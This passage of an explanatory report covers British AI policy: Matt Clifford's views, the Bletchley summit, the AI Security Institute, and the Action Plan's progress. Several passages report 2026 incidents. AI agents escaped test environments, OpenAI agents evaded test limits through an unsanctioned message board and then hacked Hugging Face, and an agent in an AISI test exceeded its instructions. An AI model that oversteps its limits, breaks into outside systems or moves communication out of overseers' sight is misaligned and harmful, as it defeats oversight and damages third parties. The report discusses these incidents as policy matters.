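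The episode bears out his warning about dependence, but more data centres in Britain would not have helped, because British firms lost access to the models themselves. They would have needed a comparable model that Washington could not withdraw. *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (University of Oxford, 2026) makes the related point that Britain hosts a good deal of AI infrastructure but does not control enough of it to depend on in a crisis.

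Clifford's idea of AI sovereignty does cover companies as well as buildings. He dismissed self-sufficiency as impossible even for the United States, and gave three reasons for wanting some important AI companies at home:

- Britain would have a seat at the table when countries negotiate over how to govern AI.
- It would have something to bargain with, including against allies. He had negotiated with two American administrations and felt the lack of it.
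- Enough of the profits would arise in Britain for the government to tax them and decide how to share the gains.

He spent the most time on the last of these. He argued that in earlier waves of technology, the country that went through the disruption also got much of the new wealth, and the welfare state used some of it to protect people who lost out. With AI, he said, Britain could suffer the disruption while the wealth goes elsewhere. He took Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in 2025 as a warning of this, and summed up the speech as a future of American models running on American chips.

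### Why he puts adoption first

Even so, when Rajan asked what the government should do now, Clifford said that British firms and public services should adopt AI quickly and well. He expects AI to transform all the industries Britain relies on for growth (life sciences, finance, professional services and the creative industries), and all of them have foreign competitors. The City of London could boom if it adopts AI and shrink if it does not. Britain has recently been slower than most rich countries to take up digital technology.

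He also argued from history that most of the benefit of a general-purpose technology goes to the countries that use it widely. He said inventing the steam engine mattered less than building railways to every town. In Bradford he credited this argument partly to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and called his own version "muscular adoption". He said a hospital system that works closely with an AI developer can shape the product to its needs, which he counted as a form of sovereignty.

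Clifford admitted to Rajan that putting adoption first was in tension with his worries about concentrated power. British hospitals and banks that quickly build their work around American models become more dependent on them. Working closely with a supplier gives a customer some influence, but much less if the customer has no other supplier. His critics raised the same problem in September 2026, when he went to work for one of the American suppliers.

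### Objections and his replies

Clifford said he had obsessed over criticism of his speech, including the charge that it was trickle-down economics, "Liz Truss with better PR". He replied that many of the people who would lose from a real growth policy are already rich, such as planning lawyers and landlords who profit from a shortage of homes. He also argued that redistribution alone could never have been enough, because almost nobody today would choose an equal share of Britain's income in 1900, with the medicine of the time. These are good points against defending the status quo, but they do not show that poorer people would get much of the new income, which depends on tax, wages and housing policy.

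He largely agreed with the critics on ownership. Rajan worried about an "AI aristocracy", because a few private investors own the leading companies. Clifford wanted Britain to have its own AI companies and ordinary people to own more shares through their pensions. He said that British pension funds held about three-quarters of their assets in shares in the late 1990s and hold about a quarter now. He had raised almost $1 billion for his own venture funds, none of it from British pension funds. He supports the government's effort to move pension money into private companies but finds it far too slow. He also stands to gain from the change, because he raises money for venture funds.

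Asked about jobs, he said he expected some firms to fail and others to change, and that Britain was not ready. But he thought there would almost certainly still be entry-level office jobs, because so much professional work depends on trust and legitimacy. He pointed to chess, which has grown far more popular since IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He admitted that chess is a niche. The comparison is also weak because people enjoy watching humans play chess, whereas a client who needs a contract checked mostly wants it done correctly and cheaply.

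His reply on AI's energy use was "compared to what?" He said that a meat-eater who never touches AI does far more environmental damage than a vegan who uses it constantly, and that a data centre's consumption looks smaller when divided among a billion users. These comparisons may reassure someone who feels guilty about using a chatbot, but they are little help in judging total demand or the strain on local grids, and he has said himself that power is one of the main constraints on British data centres. He conceded that engineers had not designed today's computing to save energy, and noted that ARIA was funding work on more efficient chips.

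### Less about catastrophic risk

In 2023 Clifford's public work focused on the dangers of frontier models, including catastrophic risks, but he hardly mentioned these in more than an hour with Rajan. He cited AISI as proof that government can move fast. Rajan raised the race between AI companies and the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that developers should slow down and collaborate. Clifford did not think it right to try to stop the companies, but on grounds of democratic power he wanted the state to have a say in what they do.

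This is partly because Rajan had invited him to talk about growth. Clifford had not dropped the subject entirely. In Bradford he warned that advanced systems with autonomy and access to sensitive information can act against the interests of the people operating them. He also recalled a man in a focus group who asked why humans, as the apex predator, would build a new one.

In a podcast summarised by Mondaq and recorded while he was still chair of ARIA, Clifford discussed the case for applying existing law and building up institutions such as AISI instead of passing a British AI Act. Without a law of the kind ministers had promised to consult on, AISI can test a new model before release only if the company agrees.

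## What has come of the summit, the institute and the Action Plan?

AISI has fared best of the three. It is larger and better funded than in 2023 and has an international reputation, though companies still have no legal duty to show it their models. The Bletchley summit began a series of meetings that soon turned to other subjects. In January 2026 ministers counted 38 of the Action Plan's 50 commitments as met, but some of the biggest projects were still at an early stage.

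### The summit and its successors

Critics in 2023 complained that the summit focused on distant dangers while AI was already affecting people's jobs and rights. They also objected that its promises were voluntary and that AI companies had too much say in a discussion about controlling them. More than 100 unions, charities and campaigners signed an open letter to Rishi Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". Clifford replied that the dangers were not distant, because he was worried about models due in 2024.

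The models of 2024 caused no catastrophe, so Clifford was early. But by the summer of 2026, AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into outside computer systems, which many of the summit's critics would have found far-fetched.

The complaint about voluntary promises has held up better. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, by 2024 some developers had not given the institute early access to their models. WiredGov reported that Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, wanted the next government to name such companies publicly. His committee thought they were breaking the Bletchley agreement, although the agreement's published text was too loose for withholding access to count as a breach.

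South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would hold back a model. The next two, France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India's AI Impact Summit, gave more attention to investment and economic benefits.

Britain, which had started the series of summits, refused to sign the Paris declaration, as did the United States. About 60 countries supported it. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance, by contrast, used his speech in Paris to warn against too much regulation.

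The scientific work begun at Bletchley has lasted longer than the diplomacy. Yoshua Bengio's panel published its second full report in 2026, according to Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published* (2026). More than 100 experts wrote it, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, credits Britain with shaping the state of the science through the report. Britain may get a second chance at the diplomacy. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said AI would be a central focus of the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

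The summit would almost certainly have happened without Clifford, because Sunak had announced it in June 2023, two months before appointing him. It is less certain that China would have come, since someone had to argue for inviting it.

### Do the companies' promises still count?

Early in 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (9 September 2026). Clifford's new job at the company had become public a week earlier, but there is no public evidence that he had any part in the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described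 fears in Britain that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico story that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had finished their own tests. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos a few months before, unless American officials had tested that model first.

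Washington reversed the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) called the reversal a softer stance on international safety work. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) noted that AI minister Kanishka Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He added that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

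The promises still have some effect, because they have led to AISI testing dozens of models. But they work only while both the company and the American government are willing. Clifford warned MPs in 2023 that the companies could walk away, but he did not mention that a friendly government might ask them to.

In July several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. On 4 September, in the same letter in which she objected to Clifford's two jobs, Chi Onwurah asked what companies had to report after such an incident, how confident ministers were in the companies' own safety tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published her questions.

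The closest thing to a public answer came three days later, when Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several incidents of this kind. He stressed that all had arisen in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that can respond when agents go wrong. He did not say whether voluntary commitments were enough, and he proposed no duty to report incidents. His argument that ordinary precautions would have stopped these agents leaves open why well-funded companies had not taken them, and whether anyone should oblige them to.

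He had been no more direct in May, when an MP asked him the same question in the Commons. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records him pointing to existing rules that apply where people use AI and to new powers over chatbots. Neither sets requirements for developers before they release a model. By 9 October, President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. The American government, long hostile to binding rules, had gone further than the British one on this point.

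### AISI after three years

The government gave AISI £240 million in its 2025 spending review. If that covers the review's three years of day-to-day budgets, it comes to £80 million a year, up from £50 million at the start. The UK government says that by January 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 frontier models. No other government body that regularly tests these models has as much money, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites.

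AISI's researchers have published a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, ten papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and a Frontier AI Trends Report. In May 2026 they reported that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. In June, according to the institute's list of publications, they released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

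AISI has also had failures. One of the agents that went beyond its instructions in the summer of 2026 was running in an AISI test, with internet access that the institute had deliberately switched on. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, though a body that judges other people's safeguards might have been expected to have these already. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). His letter went to Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser, who is now AISI's director.

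Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah that the institute's new name, with "Security" in place of "Safety", better reflected its focus, and gave as examples chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Sims reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted the focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth also announced a new team on criminal misuse. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the industry, was more worried by the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the government turning towards military uses of AI while the models themselves had serious security flaws.

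Kyle's examples all involve people misusing AI. In the incidents of 2026, agents exceeded their orders without a criminal directing them, which is closer to what many researchers mean by "safety". AISI had kept working on that problem, including through an international fund for alignment research (making AI systems do what their developers intend). The name change seems to have mattered more as a signal to Washington and companies than as a guide to the scientists' work.

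### The promised law

Britain has no law on advanced AI, although ministers had promised to consult on one. PoliticsHome had quoted Kyle as saying that Labour would make the voluntary codes statutory and require frontier companies to release their safety data. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) confirmed that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

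Byrne's committee admires AISI but found ten gaps in the arrangements around it. The institute cannot require a company to hand over a model, companies need not report incidents, no independent body has to verify their safety claims, and no authority can stop a release. The MPs recommend targeted laws to fill the gaps and a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

Ministers have kept their options open on legislation. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, they would not support a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligence, but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described the proposals as tweaks to legislation. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world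 on frontier AI safety*, found that the government could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

### How much of the Action Plan exists?

By January 2026 the UK government had carried out 38 of the plan's 50 recommendations, according to its own progress report. In March ministers dropped their preferred copyright reform, so at least one recommendation was further from being carried out than when Clifford wrote it. Rajan was wrong to say in his April interview that the government had enacted the plan in full.

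The figure of 38 is also the government's assessment of its own work. Ministers accepted nearly all of the plan in January 2025, and much of what they listed a year later was first steps, such as choosing a site, setting a budget or inviting bids. The table separates those steps from results that people can already use.

| Area | What the plan wanted | Accepted in January 2025? | Position in January 2026 | Stage |
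|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | At least 20 times more by 2030 | Yes | 21 exaflops, against a target of 420 | Begun |
| AI Growth Zones | Faster planning and power for data centres | Yes | Five zones chosen; a new unit to get them built | Begun |
| National Data Library | At least five valuable datasets opened | Yes | Over £100 million, guidelines and a first call for ideas | Begun |
| UK Sovereign AI | A unit to invest in AI companies | Yes | Unit set up with up to £500 million; main phase due in April | Unit delivered, investment begun |
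| Copyright | Text and data mining rules as competitive as the EU's | No answer | No reform; ministers dropped their preferred option in March | Not delivered |
| Public services | Find, test and then spread useful AI tools | Yes | A third of NHS chest X-rays use AI; most other tools in trials | Partly delivered |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Public capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, which the UK government presents as a tenfold increase. But the 2030 target of 420 exaflops is 20 times the 2025 figure, so the whole twentyfold expansion is still to come, and capacity must grow by about 82 per cent a year to reach it. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, was already lowering expectations. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reported her saying that Britain should not try to "outrun the US or China" on data centres.

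Ministers said the Growth Zones were generating £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Most of this has yet to happen, and the same report lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as a task for 2026. Power is the main obstacle. An unnamed official told The Spectator that Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, would not let data centres go ahead of wind farms in the queue for scarce grid connections. The official gave one side of a dispute inside government, but the claim is consistent with Clifford's own account of where the plan stalled.

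The sovereign AI unit had spent £8 million on data for drug discovery and given computing time to researchers and start-ups, though its first-year achievements did not include a stake in any company. The data library had a budget but was still asking researchers which datasets they wanted. A separate health data service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome foundation, had just appointed its chief executive.

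In public services, the X-rays are a real achievement, covering 2.4 million scans. Elsewhere the numbers are small. Minute, a tool that writes up meetings, supported 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. The Spectator reported that NHS England told family doctors not to use some AI transcription tools because nobody had tested them properly. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) reports that DSIT also postponed most of its deadlines for improving how government uses AI, from early 2026 to the autumn or later. Those deadlines came from a committee of MPs rather than the plan, but they cover old computer systems and procurement, which the plan also depends on.

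Reviews of the Action Plan's first year were mixed. techUK, the industry's trade body, welcomed the breadth of the work and wanted ministers to concentrate on delivery. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave it "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and pointed out that the government had met only half the recommendations on regulation. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) found that leading British AI firms had raised over £20 billion in private money, but doubted that the infrastructure was keeping up. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (2026), the business professor Feng Li dismissed the anniversary claims as a "predictable flurry of reassurance".

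The politics researchers Critch and Luke had predicted much of the trouble. Their paper, *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?*, argued that Britain lacked the necessary energy and hardware, that access to data would be politically contentious, and that AI could widen regional inequality. They have been right so far about energy and data. The evidence on regional inequality is less clear. Four of the five Growth Zones are in Wales, Scotland and the North East, but data centres employ few people once built.

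There is also no sign yet of the plan's hoped-for £400 billion boost to the economy from AI adoption by 2030. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used OECD estimates to calculate that Britain might gain at most the same amount after ten years.

Some of this would have happened without Clifford. The clearest results of the plan's first year came from two projects that Sunak's government began in 2023, before he wrote it: Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer behind almost all the new public capacity, and the fund that paid for AI in X-ray departments. The case for his influence is stronger on later spending. In August 2024, while he was working on the review, the new Labour government shelved £500 million for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Within a year it had restored the Edinburgh machine, with £750 million, and committed £2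 billion to computing. Ministers might have changed their minds without him, but his plan gave them a target and a public reason to do so.

### The copyright retreat

The EU, Clifford's model for copyright reform, lets developers copy works for analysis unless the owner objects. The British government's consultation proposed a similar rule, under which AI companies could train on any work they had lawful access to unless the rights holder opted out.

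Musicians, writers and publishers objected that this put the burden on individual artists, who would have to find and use an opt-out for every work with no reliable way of knowing who had copied what. Supporters answered that developers would otherwise train their models in countries with looser rules, so Britain would lose the industry and its creators would be no better paid. In 2025 the House of Lords, led on this issue by Beeban Kidron, repeatedly tried to make AI companies disclose the works they used. Ministers resisted, and their data bill passed without such a duty.

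Ministers gave way on the main point in March 2026, when the government said it no longer preferred a broad copyright exception with an opt-out. It confirmed this to a Lords committee in May, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The committee's chair, Barbara Keeley, called the old approach unworkable and asked ministers to support the growing market in licences. Clifford's idea of a licensed training set of British material, which ministers had only partly accepted, has made more progress. Twelve institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum, are now testing a marketplace for such licences.

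### Did Britain trade safety for growth?

In February 2024, before Labour took office, a Lords committee concluded that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and that Britain risked depending on foreign companies for a critical technology, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The American export order of June 2026 seemed to bear out the warning about dependence. The most favourable verdict on the government's AI policy comes from a former adviser quoted in *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), who called AI "a bright spot" in a government where little else was working, but thought ministers were in danger of "blowing it".

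The harshest official assessment is the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee accepts that ministers have reduced some risks, especially to national security, but thinks a focus on growth has left the public with patchy protection. For example, a worker whom an AI system wrongly flags for discipline may not know that AI was involved, and may find that no regulator is responsible for it. The committee wants an AI bill, a dedicated regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The Bletchley summit had also treated most of the harms the committee describes as secondary, so it is hard to blame them on the later turn to growth.

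Others deny that there was a choice to make. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the AI minister Viscount Camrose was asked in 2023 whether Britain wanted to be a hub for safety or to seize the opportunities, and he suggested that this might be "a false dichotomy". Clifford's work gives this view some support, since he asked ministers in his growth plan to expand AISI and they did. Byrne's committee also links the two aims. It argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, but concludes that Britain needs binding rules to earn that trust.

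The same government has pursued both aims in its spending, paying for more testing and more computing power. Combining them in law has been harder. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in British data centres have a reason to hesitate before giving officials the power to block those companies' products, which probably explains part of the delay.
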